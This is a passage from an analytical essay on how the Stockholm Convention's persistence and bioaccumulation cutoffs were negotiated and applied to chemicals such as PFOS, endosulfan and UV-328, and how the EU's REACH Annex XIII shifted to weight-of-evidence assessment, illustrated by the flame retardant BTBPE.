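As a rough calculation, if a fish is 5% fat and its fat takes up a chemical as octanol does, the BCF is 0.05 times Kow. A log Kow of 5 then corresponds to a BCF of 5,000, the same as the main cutoff, while a log Kow of 4 corresponds to a BCF of only 500. On these assumptions, a log Kow cutoff of 4 includes a wide safety margin, which is roughly what Denmark meant by calling it a precautionary value. Denmark also wanted to give companies a reason to measure the BCF directly. The lower cutoff would have done that, because the maker of an untested chemical with a log Kow of 4.5 could have used a measured BCF below 5,000 to show that it did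 not meet the numerical criterion.

Calculating bioaccumulation from log Kow ignores metabolism, and many animals break down chemicals that dissolve well in fat. UNEP therefore advised using log Kow mainly for screening and confirming high values with animal tests. The United States took the same position in Vienna, and the experts agreed that the later risk profile must include a measured bioconcentration or bioaccumulation factor unless monitoring data could serve instead.

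In Bangkok, Colombia drew attention to long-lasting pesticides that do not bioaccumulate. In Vienna, it asked how the criteria would treat a persistent chemical that spreads over long distances and is highly toxic to wildlife but does not bioaccumulate. Denmark answered that such a chemical could qualify under the clause for chemicals with lower BCFs but other reasons for concern.

The final text supports Denmark's answer and widens it. It drops the condition about a BCF below 5,000 and adds "high bio-accumulation in other species" to toxicity as an example, after Denmark observed that build-up through the food chain in non-aquatic species could also count. The committee later needed that kind of evidence for PFOS. A manufacturer could still object that the treaty's preamble describes POPs as chemicals that bioaccumulate, and that a clause under the heading of bioaccumulation should not admit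 a chemical that doesn't bioaccumulate. Denmark's route would also do little to address the chemical that McLachlan worries about, which reaches people through drinking water, unless that chemical was highly toxic.

### Whether to compare toxicity with exposure

Governments disagreed about how much evidence of adverse effects a nominating government should have to provide at the screening stage. The United States and Australia wanted it to show that toxicity was a concern at the levels of the chemical found or predicted far from the source. Finland, Norway and Germany did not want to make evidence of exposure mandatory. The Gambia warned that many countries would find it difficult to compare toxicity with exposure, even with help, and said the treaty should not deter them from nominating chemicals. Sweden went further and argued that build-up after long-range transport was reason enough for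 concern, even without toxicity data.

Whether a proposal had to include the comparison was partly a scientific question, since a toxic chemical does no harm at a low enough dose. But the answer also determined which countries could realistically use the procedure. The Vienna text left the wording unsettled, with "should", "needs to" and "where possible" as bracketed alternatives.

### How the brackets closed

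The experts sent the negotiators a text that left the cutoffs for half-life in water and log Kow open, with a summary of the arguments on each side. Neither was settled until the final round in Johannesburg in December 2000. There, India supported six months in water and a log Kow of 5. Canada, speaking for several members of the UN's group of Western countries, proposed a package of two months in water, a log Kow of 5 and a statement of concern from the nominating government. The meeting accepted the package.

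The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports no new evidence on either number at that meeting. The EU got its figure for water and Japan got its figure for log Kow, which looks like a trade, although log Kow 5 also matched the BCF cutoff better. Negotiators moved the comparison of toxicity with exposure from the criteria to the statement of concern. Governments have to provide it there only "where possible", so a chemical can pass the screen without it.

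The negotiators also made the numbers hard to change by requiring consensus for any amendment to Annex D. The EU and the United States disagreed over whether a new listing should bind a government automatically unless it opted out, but both wanted the consensus rule, and the other delegations agreed to it. A single government can therefore block a change to the cutoffs, so the committee has to rely on the alternative routes and on Article 8(3) when a chemical fits them badly.

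## How the Stockholm review committee applies its criteria

The Stockholm Convention's review committee first met in November 2005. In May 2009 the parties listed nine chemicals or groups on its recommendation, the first additions to the original 12. A draft report by Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare on bringing those listings into Japanese law, *残留性有機汚染物質に関するストックホルム条約の附属書改正に係る化学物質の審査及び製造等の規制に関する法律に基づく追加措置について*, gives the data on each. Only some of the nine clearly exceeded the bioconcentration factor (BCF) cutoff of 5,000.

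| Listed in 2009 | Reported BCF | Against the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Chlordecone, an insecticide | 60,200 in fish | Above |
| Hexabromobiphenyl, a flame retardant | 18,100 in minnows; 4,700 to 16,000 in carp | Mostly above |
| Pentachlorobenzene, a pesticide | 1,085 to 23,000 in fish | Both sides |
| Lindane, an insecticide | 10 to 6,000 in laboratory tests on aquatic life | Both sides |
| HexaBDE and heptaBDE, flame retardants | 2,580 to 5,640 in carp for hexaBDE; below 4 for heptaBDE | Both sides |
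| TetraBDE and pentaBDE, flame retardants | No BCF given; log Kow of 6.5 to 7.4 | Above on log Kow |
| PFOS | 2,400 to 3,100 in fish | Below |
| Alpha-HCH, a by-product of lindane | 1,100 to 2,800 in fish | Below |
| Beta-HCH, a by-product of lindane | 1,460 in zebrafish | Below |

If the committee had applied only the numerical bioaccumulation cutoff, it would have rejected PFOS and both HCHs, a third of its first batch, and could have argued either way about three more. The HCHs would also have failed on log Kow, since theirs is about 3.8, below even the cutoff of 4 that Denmark had wanted. The evidence for them came from food chains. Beta-HCH had a food-web magnification factor (the rise in concentration with each step up the food web) of 7.2, about the same as heavily chlorinated PCBs, which were among the treaty's original 12 chemicals.

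HeptaBDE's bioconcentration factor (BCF) in carp is less than a thousandth of the cutoff, yet farmed salmon retained 95% of the heptaBDE in their feed. Chemicals that barely dissolve in water reach fish mostly through food, but the BCF measures only uptake from water.

### PFOS and the animals that breathe air

PFOS met the persistence criterion easily. Its half-life by reaction with water was at least 41 years, and tests with sludge, soil and sediment found no sign that microbes broke it down. The bioaccumulation criterion was harder to meet because the bioconcentration factor (BCF) was about 2,400 in whole fish, 2,796 in bluegill sunfish, and 2,900 in the liver and 3,100 in the blood plasma of rainbow trout.

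The committee turned to the clauses that allow alternative evidence, such as high bioaccumulation in other species and monitoring data from living things. Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare reports estimates that mink carried about 22 times the concentration in fish, and polar bears more than 160 times the concentration in Arctic seals. Researchers had also found high levels in Arctic animals far from any source.

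The usual explanation is that a fish can lose PFOS through its gills into the surrounding water, while a mammal can breathe out only chemicals that evaporate, and PFOS hardly evaporates. PFOS also binds to proteins rather than collecting in fat. The ministry therefore suggests that a BCF cutoff designed for fat-soluble chemicals may not suit it.

The ratios are uncertain because they compare concentrations in different animals, with no controlled feeding, and a ratio between livers may overstate the ratio for the whole body. But even if the polar bear figure were ten times too high, the concentration in bears would still be 16 times that in seals. I think the committee had better evidence here than the cutoff could supply.

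The parties listed PFOS in Annex B, which restricts a chemical without banning it, and allowed it in semiconductors, metal plating and firefighting foam, among other uses. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *22nd Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee*, the committee's agenda for September 2026 still included a review of whether the remaining uses are necessary.

### PFOA and the weaker version of the same argument

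Manufacturers used PFOA, a close relative of PFOS, to make non-stick coatings. Its risk profile again relied on biomagnification, even though it stated that neither PFOA's BCF nor its log Kow met the bioaccumulation cutoffs. According to McLachlan, the results varied widely this time, with some studies finding biomagnification and others not. The committee relied on selected studies in air-breathing animals and on PFOA's presence in wildlife to conclude that the chemical bioaccumulates.

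Citing selected studies weakens the committee's case, because a reader who sees only the favourable ones cannot tell whether it weighed the rest. A better defence of the result is that, if the mechanism that explained the bioaccumulation of PFOS also applies to PFOA, studies in air-breathing animals are more relevant than studies in fish, so the committee had a reason to prefer them before seeing their results.

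The parties listed PFOA in 2019. At their 2022 meeting they listed PFHxS, another perfluorinated acid and the only chemical the committee had put forward (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 6–17 June 2022*, 2022). They added the long-chain perfluorocarboxylic acids in 2025.

### Whether to waive the bioaccumulation criterion

Before the parties listed PFOA, McLachlan thought that the committee's workaround for the cutoff would eventually fail. He argues that bioaccumulation can increase exposure but is not necessary for it. The drafters made it a criterion because the chemicals that caused concern in the 1990s built up in seals, whales and the people who ate them. Persistence is a better justified criterion because it determines whether people can reverse exposure after they discover harm.

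His main example is drinking water. Suppose a person drinks two litres a day containing 1 microgram per litre of a persistent chemical, and the body eliminates half of the amount it holds each day. The amount in the body settles at about 3 micrograms. For a chemical with a half-life in the body of three years, it would settle at about 3,200 micrograms. The chemical with the one-day half-life does not accumulate in any ordinary sense, but the person carries those 3 micrograms for as long as the water stays contaminated, which could be decades. Whether that does harm depends on how toxic the chemical is.

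McLachlan says that for a chemical like this, a looser reading of the criterion would not be enough and the committee would have to waive it. He points to a proposal from the German Environment Agency to screen chemicals in water for persistence, mobility and toxicity, with mobility replacing bioaccumulation. He also thinks the committee should rely less on the separate criteria and more on the comparison of toxicity with exposure that Annex D asks for where possible, using models to estimate exposure.

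Since 2018, the predicted false negatives have not occurred among the perfluorinated acids that governments have nominated, because the alternative clauses admitted PFOA, PFHxS and the long-chain acids. McLachlan had noted that, of the 16 chemicals added by then, only PFOS lay far outside the original chemical domain. At least four of the nine added since are neither chlorinated nor brominated.

This answers him on those acids but not on the drinking-water chemical, because all the successful cases had some evidence of build-up in animals. Governments may hesitate to spend years nominating a chemical without such evidence. If they don't nominate it, the committee would never see the false negative.

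### Half-lives on both sides of six months

Persistence has been difficult to judge because measurements vary widely from place to place. Alpha-HCH had a half-life of 55 days in a sandy soil in subtropical India and 161 days in a temperate region, both under the six-month cutoff. In a long field study in Canada, 4% of it remained after 15 years. If the same proportion disappeared each year, its half-life there was about 3.2 years.

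The figures for beta-HCH in soil range even more widely:

- The Indian soil gave half-lives of 100 and 184 days, one on each side of the cutoff.
- In Japanese farmland, 30% remained after 570 days, which implies a half-life of about 330 days.
- In Canada, 44% remained after 15 years, which implies nearly 13 years.

Averaging the fast and slow breakdown rates would make little sense. The treaty addresses pollution in places far from the source, many of them cold, so the slow rates are more relevant. A government in the tropics could fairly reply that the fast rates apply to its own fields.

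Endosulfan, an insecticide that farmers used on cotton, tea and vegetables, also raised the question of whether to count a chemical's breakdown products when judging its persistence. *Stockholm Convention* (2005), a survey of candidates by the conservation group WWF, found that endosulfan did not appear to meet the persistence cutoff for water, except perhaps in slightly acidic water without oxygen. Many soil studies also found half-lives under six months. But endosulfan breaks down into endosulfan sulfate, which is itself persistent and toxic, and the combined half-life of the two exceeded six months in some soils. WWF added that endosulfan could "arguably" meet the non-numerical clause on persistence.

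The bioaccumulation data for endosulfan were also mixed. One test on zebrafish gave a BCF of 2,650, and another study reported 11,000. Mammals metabolise endosulfan, which limits biomagnification, though researchers had found it in Arctic seals and beluga whales. A sponsor and an opponent of listing could each summarise this file accurately and reach opposite conclusions.

Chlorpyrifos, another insecticide, presented similar difficulties when the European Union nominated it in 2021. Its reported half-lives in soil range from days to more than a year, depending on the soil, the temperature and the dose. Most measured BCFs in fish are below 5,000. The case for bioaccumulation drew on chlorpyrifos's high toxicity, since a chemical that harms animals at very low concentrations can do damage with less buildup. Denmark had made the same argument to Colombia in 1999, but here it was applied to a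 chemical that does bioaccumulate to some degree.

In January 2022, at its 17th meeting, the committee found that chlorpyrifos met the Annex D screening criteria (InforMEA, *Decision POPRC-17/4*). The parties listed it in 2025, with exemptions. Because Annex D lets toxicity count towards two of its four criteria, a very toxic chemical has to meet something closer to three separate criteria than four.

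### UV-328 and transport in plastic

UV-328 protects plastics and coatings from sunlight. It was an unusual candidate because it contains no chlorine, bromine or fluorine. Part of the case for long-range transport was that plastic debris carries it across the sea. Seabirds swallow the debris, and some of the UV-328 passes into their tissues.

Annex D lists air, water and migratory species as routes of long-range transport. Floating debris travels by water and a seabird may well be a migratory species, so counting an additive carried by either stretches the wording only a little. The amounts carried could also matter. In an invented example, a one-gram plastic fragment containing 0.1% of an additive holds 1 milligram of it, as much as a million litres of seawater at 1 nanogram per litre.

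One objection to counting transport in drifting plastic is that almost any additive can travel this way. The long-range transport criterion would then no longer distinguish between plastic additives, and the committee would have to rely on the other three criteria. The Convention partly answers this objection by requiring potential for transfer to a receiving environment. An additive that stays in the plastic should fail, while one that leaches into a bird's stomach oil or fat could pass. The committee can measure this transfer, although the Convention doesn't set a minimum amount.

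In September 2022, the committee recommended listing UV-328 with exemptions, as Chemycal's *Outcome of the 18th meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee* reports, and the parties listed it in 2023. At the same 2022 meeting, the committee recommended listing Dechlorane Plus, a chlorinated flame retardant that had passed screening in 2019.

### A vote on endosulfan and nine years on chlorinated paraffins

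The committee tries to agree by consensus. If that fails, the treaty lets it adopt a recommendation by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting, which is 21 votes if all 31 take part. The committee had to vote on endosulfan. India, a major producer, disputed the evidence and objected to deciding by vote, but the committee voted to pass endosulfan at screening in 2008 and voted again at the later stages. The parties listed it in 2011, with exemptions for particular crops and pests.

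A vote decides what the committee will do but doesn't define "sufficiently persistent". Sunstein's point about standards applies here in reverse, since the outcome depends more on who sits on the committee when the clause is vaguer. Governments nominate the members, so producers' interests probably affect the science sometimes. The exemptions then gave the side that lost the vote some of what it wanted.

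Short-chain chlorinated paraffins, used in metalworking fluids and plastics, took longer to list although they failed no screening criterion. The committee passed them at screening in 2006 but did not adopt a risk profile until 2015, and the parties listed them in 2017. Members disagreed about whether levels in remote places were high enough to cause harm. Negotiators had made this comparison of toxicity with exposure optional at screening, but disagreement over it at the next stage delayed the listing for years.

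The committee moved much faster on medium-chain chlorinated paraffins than on short-chain ones. It screened the medium-chain paraffins in January 2022 and adopted their risk profile that September, whereas the same stage took nine years for the short-chain paraffins. More data probably helped, as did precedent, because members had already debated how such mixtures behave.

### What the committee has turned away

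The parties had added 25 chemicals or groups by the end of 2025, counting the 16 that McLachlan recorded and nine since. These 25 and a group of brominated dioxins had all passed screening, for a total of at least 26. No nomination appears to have been finally rejected at screening.

The closest any chemical has come to failing is a postponed decision. In 2011 the committee put off its decision on pentachlorophenol, a wood preservative. WWF, which wanted it listed, had conceded in 2005 that it might not meet the persistence criterion, that its BCF was not typically high and that its estimated half-life in air was under two days. In 2012 the committee accepted that pentachlorophenol did not meet all the criteria by itself, but passed it, with its salts and esters, because it turns into pentachloroanisole, which researchers had found in Arctic air and wildlife. The parties listed it in 2015.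 The committee also postponed its decision on the insecticide dicofol, from 2013 to 2014.

The parties have sometimes listed only part of what a nomination covered. The flame retardant sold as commercial octaBDE is a mixture, and in 2009 the parties listed its hexaBDE and heptaBDE components but not its octaBDE component, whose BCF in carp was below 9.5.

Governments choose which chemicals to nominate and have little reason to spend years on one they expect to fail, so a 100% pass rate does not by itself show that the screening test is too lenient. A slightly better denominator is the list of 20 chemicals or groups that WWF named as candidates in April 2005, before the committee had met. The parties have since listed 17 of them, at least in part. The other three are tetrachlorobenzene, octachlorostyrene and polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons. But WWF picked its candidates because they looked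 like POPs, so this result is also weak evidence of how the committee would treat an ordinary chemical.

Computer screening gives some idea of what governments may be leaving out. Breivik, McLachlan and Wania (2023), in *Added value of the emissions fractions approach*, ran 12,615 high-volume chemicals through a model with one compartment each for air, water and soil. They set the threshold for each measure at the lowest value among 14 established POPs. The usual combination of travel distance and overall persistence flagged 1,205 chemicals, or 9.6%. A measure of the fraction of emissions that ends up in the soil and water of remote regions flagged 2,980, or 23.6%.

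Breivik and colleagues conclude that simple measures, including half-life cutoffs, may screen out many chemicals that could do harm far from where they are released. Their larger figure is not a count of missed POPs, because the measure ignores toxicity and the amount of a chemical that people release, and because setting each threshold at the lowest-scoring POP makes it easy to meet. But the committee has screened only a few dozen nominations in 20 years, a small fraction of the chemicals such a model would flag.

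### Whether flexible criteria are empty

Companies facing a listing, and some governments, have complained that criteria with so many alternatives exclude nothing. They argue that if a low BCF does not count against listing a chemical that builds up in bears, and a short half-life does not count against listing one that lasts longer in the cold, a manufacturer cannot know what evidence would clear its product. The committee has never issued a final rejection, which supports their complaint. McLachlan's account of PFOS also supports it, although he is critical of the cutoff. He suggests that the argument for PFOS succeeded "presumably because there was a consensus" that it caused harmful exposure that would be hard to reverse. On that account, members first agreed that PFOS was a POP and then found a clause to fit.

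This criticism has some merit, but "empty" is too strong. The alternative routes still require particular kinds of evidence, such as concentrations in predators or residues in remote wildlife, which most industrial chemicals would not produce. The polar bear data could have shown the opposite. When a chemical passes screening, the committee is also committed only to writing a risk profile, and the chlorinated paraffins show that the committee can be hard to persuade at that stage.

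The complaint about predictability is stronger, since a company cannot easily find out whether a new molecule will turn up in polar bears in 20 years. Precedent helps somewhat. After PFOS, PFOA and PFHxS, no maker of a long-chain perfluorinated acid could reasonably have expected a low fish BCF to prevent a listing. A new class of chemical has no precedent, and a manufacturer can rely on the numerical cutoffs less than it might appear. When the committee relies on an alternative clause, it could reduce the problem by stating what finding would have led it to reject the chemical.

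### The 2025 listings and the 2026 meeting

In 2025 the parties listed chlorpyrifos, medium-chain chlorinated paraffins and the long-chain perfluorocarboxylic acids. All three had gone through screening at the same meeting in January 2022, a little over three years earlier.

The committee has moved more slowly on the brominated dioxins. Switzerland nominated these by-products of waste incineration and metalworking as relatives of the chlorinated dioxins on the original list. The committee passed them at screening in 2024. A year later, its members agreed that the chemicals met all the criteria for a POP but did not agree on whether global controls were warranted, according to *Experts defer decision on new dioxins* (2025), a statement from the BRS Secretariat, which serves the convention. They wanted more evidence linking long-range transport to effects on human health. The committee was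 due to consider a revised risk profile at its meeting in Rome on 21–25 September 2026.

Two flame retardants used in plastics were up for screening at that meeting. Norway had nominated DBDPE and the European Union had nominated TBPH. DBDPE has ten bromine atoms, more than heptaBDE or octaBDE, so a BCF test in fish may well be as uninformative for DBDPE as it was for those two, and the argument is likely to depend on feeding studies and wildlife data. National Law Review's *Potential Listing of Flame Retardants DBDPE and TBPH in Stockholm Convention* reports from Norway's nomination that production and use of DBDPE grew over the past decade largely because companies needed to replace decaBDE, a flame retardant the parties had listed in 2017.

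## How the EU moved from fixed criteria to weight of evidence in 2011

Both flame retardants that the Stockholm committee was due to screen in September 2026 had already met a different set of criteria in the European Union. *Weight-of-evidence in PBT assessment* (2023), a set of worked examples from the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), lists TBPH as very persistent and very bioaccumulative. In October 2025, a committee of member states agreed that DBDPE is also very persistent and very bioaccumulative, according to National Law Review's *ECHA’s Member State Committee Identifies DBDPE as SVHC* (2025).

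Annex XIII of REACH, the EU's main law on industrial chemicals, sets out the criteria for two classes of substance: PBT substances, which are persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic, and vPvB substances, which are very persistent and very bioaccumulative. A substance can be classed as vPvB without evidence that it is toxic. *Framework to Improve the Use of Weight of Evidence in Persistence Assessments* (Hughes, Griffiths and Swansborough, 2022), a report for the European chemical industry's association, explains that regulators thought risk estimates were too uncertain for chemicals that persist and accumulate to this degree.

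A chemical in either class can go on the EU's Candidate List of substances of very high concern. Listing brings legal duties for suppliers, and the EU may later forbid uses it has not authorised. Unlike a pass under the Stockholm criteria, a finding under Annex XIII settles whether the chemical has the hazard.

### The two versions of Annex XIII

The original annex is short. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Annex XIII Criteria for the identification of persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic substances* (2006), a substance "is identified as a PBT substance if it fulfils the criteria" for all three properties. The numbers were these:

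| Measure | PBT | vPvB |
|---|---|---|
| Half-life in marine water | Above 60 days | Above 60 days |
| Half-life in fresh or estuarine water | Above 40 days | Above 60 days |
| Half-life in marine sediment | Above 180 days | Above 180 days |
| Half-life in fresh or estuarine sediment | Above 120 days | Above 180 days |
| Half-life in soil | Above 120 days | Above 180 days |
| BCF | Above 2,000 | Above 5,000 |
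| Highest long-term concentration with no observed effect on aquatic life | Below 0.01 mg per litre | Not required |

Under the fixed criteria, a chemical counted as persistent if it had a long enough half-life in any one medium. It could count as toxic without meeting a concentration threshold, for example if it was officially classified as a carcinogen. But assessors could establish bioaccumulation only from the bioconcentration factor (BCF), using measured data from aquatic species, so a chemical that built up in seals but not in fish could not qualify as bioaccumulative.

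The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 253/2011* (2011) replaced the whole annex and left every number in the table alone. Its main change was a new instruction: "a weight-of-evidence determination using expert judgement shall be applied", comparing all relevant and available information with the criteria. This holds in particular where the criteria "cannot be applied directly to the available information". Other changes were smaller:

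- Assessors may use the concentration that affects 10% of test organisms in place of the no-effect concentration, with the same limit of 0.01 mg per litre.
- The toxicity categories took new names to match a newer law on labelling.
- A list of acceptable evidence replaced the demand for measured data from aquatic species. It includes human blood and milk, elevated levels in endangered animals, and biomagnification.
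- Assessors must consider a substance's constituents and breakdown products, which had caused trouble in the Stockholm review of endosulfan.

The new text does not explain how to compare a study of human milk with the BCF cutoff of 5,000. In 2023 the EU identified the industrial chemical BCPS as vPvB, although its measured BCF in fish is 82, about a sixtieth of the cutoff. ECHA lists the evidence that outweighed the fish result: higher levels in guillemots, cormorants and seals than in their prey, slow elimination from rats, and a comparison with known POPs at the top of the food chain.

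The BCF of BCPS had been measured, so nobody was estimating whether it might exceed 5,000. The assessors instead used the cutoff as an indication of how much build-up matters under the law, and looked for a similar amount in air-breathing animals. That reading seems sensible, for the same reasons as with PFOS. But the annex gives no way to convert a BCF in fish into a half-life in rats, and companies have taken disputes over this kind of judgment to the EU courts.

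### Why the Commission changed the test and kept the numbers

REACH required the Commission to review Annex XIII by December 2008. The 2011 regulation briefly justifies the change by citing "experience", including experience at international level, and cases in which applying the criteria "is not straightforward". Its reasons mention no specific chemical and give no count of wrong decisions under the old text, so they do not show how badly that text had performed.

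A company that registers a chemical in small volumes has to supply only basic data, such as a log Kow and a quick biodegradation test. The 2006 annex set its cutoffs for half-lives and measured BCFs, so assessors could not apply them to these data. The 2011 version lets assessors use the basic data as a screen and requires the company to find out more if the screen raises a concern. If the screen shows no sign of persistence or bioaccumulation, the company does not have to do more tests, because the Commission wanted to avoid unnecessary studies.

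The review could also have covered the numerical cutoffs. According to Hughes and colleagues, the cutoffs for water and sediment came from 2003 EU guidance, which drew mainly on criteria for protecting the north-east Atlantic, and the drafters of REACH added cutoffs for soil. The EU had also favoured a BCF cutoff of 2,000 in the Stockholm talks. Hughes and colleagues argue that such cutoffs reflect policy aims as well as science, so no value is objectively correct, and that governments should review them periodically. By that reasoning, the Commission could not have decided whether to change them on scientific grounds alone.

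### From screening to a conclusion

The annex and ECHA's guidance on it, a long chapter known as R.11, lead an assessor through roughly these steps.

1. Screen the basic data. A poor result in a quick biodegradation test, or a computer prediction of slow breakdown, suggests persistence. A log Kow above 4.5 suggests bioaccumulation.
2. If the screen raises a concern, gather assessment information. For persistence this means half-lives from simulation tests in water, sediment or soil, along with field and monitoring studies. For bioaccumulation it means fish studies and the other evidence on the 2011 list. A company that can show strict enough control of the chemical may skip the tests and treat it as a PBT or vPvB substance.
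3. Judge each study's reliability and relevance. Assessors commonly use the Klimisch scale, which runs from reliable without restriction, through reliable with restrictions, to not reliable. A fourth grade, "not assignable", is for studies that report too little to judge.
4. Sort the studies into lines of evidence and check whether they agree.
5. Compare everything with the cutoffs and reach a conclusion on each property. The annex requires assessors to put all results into a single determination, including those that point the other way.

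The guidance also contains its own numerical cutoffs. ECHA's *Agreement of the Member State Committee* (2022) on the flame retardant BTBPE cites two of them. Less than 20% breakdown in a certain laboratory test may be enough to confirm persistence without a simulation test, and a biomagnification factor above 1 can by itself support a finding of "very bioaccumulative". Kaplow expected precedents to turn a standard gradually into something like a rule, and here guidance has partly had that effect.

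### BTBPE and its evidence on persistence

Manufacturers add BTBPE to plastics for electronics, sometimes to replace octaBDE. No company had registered it in the EU, so assessors had no standard half-life or BCF tests. Spain proposed BTBPE as vPvB in August 2022, the committee agreed in November, and it was added to the Candidate List in 2023.

The best evidence on persistence came from plastic containers of farm soil and treated sewage, which researchers had left outdoors for a study of medicines and personal care products. Others later analysed the stored samples for flame retardants. BTBPE levels showed no decline between day 57 and day 995. With a half-life of 180 days, under 3% of the day-57 amount would have remained by day 995, and even rough measurements would almost certainly have shown a decline that large. Some flame retardants with fewer bromine atoms did decline in the same containers,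 which suggests that the soil could break chemicals down.

A second study used outdoor ponds with trays of topsoil, manure and compost in place of natural sediment. It gave a half-life of 187 days at the ponds' average temperature of 19.6 °C, which Spain converted to 383 days at the EU's reference temperature of 12 °C. Finland objected to the study in ECHA's *Comments on an Annex XV dossier* (2022), arguing that the trays did not represent real sediment and that if BTBPE had broken down quickly in them, nobody should have accepted that as evidence against persistence. Asking whether the opposite result would have been accepted is a good test of whether assessors are weighing a study by its quality or by its result.

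Spain replied that the converted half-life was well above the 180-day cutoff, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 137 to 625 days. Spain kept the study as supporting evidence and weakened the finding for sediment from "meets" the criteria to "likely" meets them. The overall result did not change, because a long half-life in soil is sufficient.

The committee also cited detections of BTBPE in lake sediment laid down 20 to 40 years earlier and in Arctic air and snow. These findings are consistent with slow breakdown, though deep sediment contains little oxygen and many chemicals last longer there than near the surface.

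### BTBPE in fish

The only BCF measured by exposing fish to BTBPE in water was between 5 and 57, in carp. The committee's assessors rejected it, mainly because the test used far more BTBPE than water can dissolve. Fish can hardly take up the undissolved part, but it counts towards the concentration in the water, which makes the BCF look too low. The assessors also preferred predicted log Kow values of about 8 to 9 to a measured value of 3.14, because the measurement method is unreliable above 4.

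In their place, the committee relied on a feeding study with rainbow trout. After 49 days on treated food, the fish lost BTBPE from their muscle at 1.28% a day, which gives a half-life of ln 2 ÷ 0.0128, or 54 days. Of the 14 models that can estimate a BCF from such a loss rate, 11 gave more than 5,000. The committee also found the half-life similar to or longer than those of chemicals already on the Candidate List, such as Dechlorane Plus.

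Comparison with earlier cases makes decisions more consistent, but it can weaken the standard. One chemical on the list, o-terphenyl, has a half-life in fish of only 8.1 days. If each new candidate had to match only the weakest earlier case, the standard would gradually move far from the original cutoff without anyone deciding to change it.

Under the 2006 text, BTBPE would almost certainly not have met the bioaccumulation criterion. Its only directly measured BCF was under 60, and rejecting that value would have left none. But the case is a weak test of the new procedure because nobody argued the opposing case. All the published comments came from governments and environmental groups, and only Finland's was critical.

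### A second opinion on the same studies

Britain has run its own version of REACH since leaving the EU, and its regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has reassessed BTBPE. HSE's *Annex 15 Report* (2026), published in July as a proposal, relied almost entirely on the studies the EU committee had used, which allows a rare comparison of how two regulators weighed nearly the same evidence.

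The EU assessors had rated the main evidence, the soil study and the trout study, reliable with restrictions, but HSE rated both "not assignable". The soil study had few samples and no measurement from day 0. The trout paper gave its results only as a graph, so HSE could not check the loss rate. The tank also held about ten times the recommended weight of fish.

HSE was also more cautious than the EU committee about the food-web evidence. Five usable studies gave food-web magnification factors of 0.4, 0.53, 1.9, 2.3 and 2.83. The EU committee called the values above 1 "clear indications" of biomagnification. HSE called the evidence mixed and used it only as supporting evidence.

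HSE nevertheless reached the same conclusion, that BTBPE is vPvB. The result may be robust, since several imperfect studies agree and their faults differ. Alternatively, the grades may have little influence on the outcome, since two main studies lost their rating and the conclusion did not change. The first explanation seems more likely for persistence, given how little BTBPE declined in three years. The case for bioaccumulation is weaker because it depends heavily on a single fish study.

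### How far results vary for one chemical

BTBPE is not unusual in having results on both sides of a cutoff. The examples below come from ECHA and HSE.

| Chemical and measure | What differed | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Pyrene, BCF | Species | Below 2,000 in fish; above 5,000 in molluscs, crustaceans and worms |
| D6, BCF in fish | Steady-state or kinetic method | 1,160; 4,419 to 12,632 |
| BTBPE, BCF from the trout study | Formula | Median of 13,218 from 13 models; 50,873 from another |
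| BTBPE, BCF predicted by one program | Counting all the BTBPE in the water, or only the dissolved part | 615; 25,900 |
| D5, half-life in sediment at 24 °C | Oxygen | 1,200 days with it; 3,100 days without |

(D5 and D6 are siloxanes, like D4. A steady-state BCF compares concentrations once they have levelled off, and a kinetic BCF compares the rates at which fish take up and lose the chemical.)

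Four of the five rows concern the BCF, and in three of them the choice of species or method determines whether the chemical exceeds a cutoff. Pyrene counts as very bioaccumulative because the annex refers to aquatic species, which need not be fish. D5 exceeds the cutoff with or without oxygen. None of these figures shows how closely two laboratories would agree if they ran the same test on the same material.

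Temperature affects almost every half-life. Hughes and colleagues report that converting a result from 20 °C to 12 °C more than doubles it. A soil half-life of 65 days at 20 °C therefore becomes more than 130 days at 12 °C, which is over the 120-day cutoff. ECHA's committee has asked for new tests at 12 °C since 2013, and assessors convert older results.

ECHA has also tightened its treatment of residues that laboratories cannot extract from soil or sediment. Assessors now count these residues as undegraded chemical unless someone shows otherwise, which also lengthens half-lives. The persistence test has become considerably stricter since 2006, although its numerical cutoffs have stayed the same.

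### Attempts to write rules for weighing

People who agree on little else complain that assessors lack clear rules for weighing evidence. In *Developing a weight-of-evidence methodology for persistence assessment of substances in the environment*, published online in 2025, Hughes, Griffiths and colleagues find that guidance is lacking both for judging single studies and for combining them. Their method, which comes with a free spreadsheet, scores each feature of a study 0, 5 or 10. It averages these scores into marks for reliability and relevance, then combines the two marks into one for the study. A critical fault reduces the mark for reliability or relevance to zero, because with simple averaging a study with nine scores of 10 and one critical fault would still score 9.

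The method then applies separate rules to each line of evidence and weights the lines to reach a conclusion. It also limits the score of any study that did not follow an OECD guideline or good laboratory practice, or that reports too little. Both of the outdoor studies on BTBPE would run into that limit. There is a case for it, since guidelines make results easier to check and compare. But companies usually commission guideline tests and university researchers usually don't, so the limit will tend to favour evidence from companies. (One of the paper's co-authors works for the oil refiners' research association and another for a cosmetics research body.)

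Hughes and colleagues demonstrate the method on the flame retardant HBCDD and call it a first attempt that needs more testing. A convincing trial would give the same files to several teams, some with the spreadsheet and some without, and see which group agreed more often. Ricardo, the consultancy that built the spreadsheet, reports in *Meet the challenge of new CLP hazard classes with simplified persistence evaluations* (2024) that EU classification guidance cites the spreadsheet for collecting data, which does not amount to endorsing its scores.

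In *PBT*, a study for the German Environment Agency, Bunke, Moch and colleagues (2020) re-examined suspected PBT substances that EU expert groups had cleared. They judged the decision well supported for 23 substances, but found some sign of a PBT property for another 22 and a strong indication that 8 were PBT. Where results conflicted, the expert groups had given priority to those that suggested a substance was not persistent or bioaccumulative, without investigating the conflict.

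These figures are not an error rate for the 2011 method, because the agency had picked the substances and an earlier expert group made some of the decisions. They do show that expert judgment can produce false negatives as well as false positives. Those experts seem to have gone wrong when resolving conflicting results, so a rule for doing that might help more than finer scores for single studies.

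### The hazard classes of 2023

In 2023 the EU added PBT and vPvB substances to its law on classification, labelling and packaging (CLP). Suppliers have to classify their own chemicals under CLP, whatever volume they sell. As a result, many more people now have to weigh evidence, most without a committee to correct them. Kaplow's reasoning would favour a rule for that many decisions, but the EU kept both the cutoffs and the weight-of-evidence instruction.

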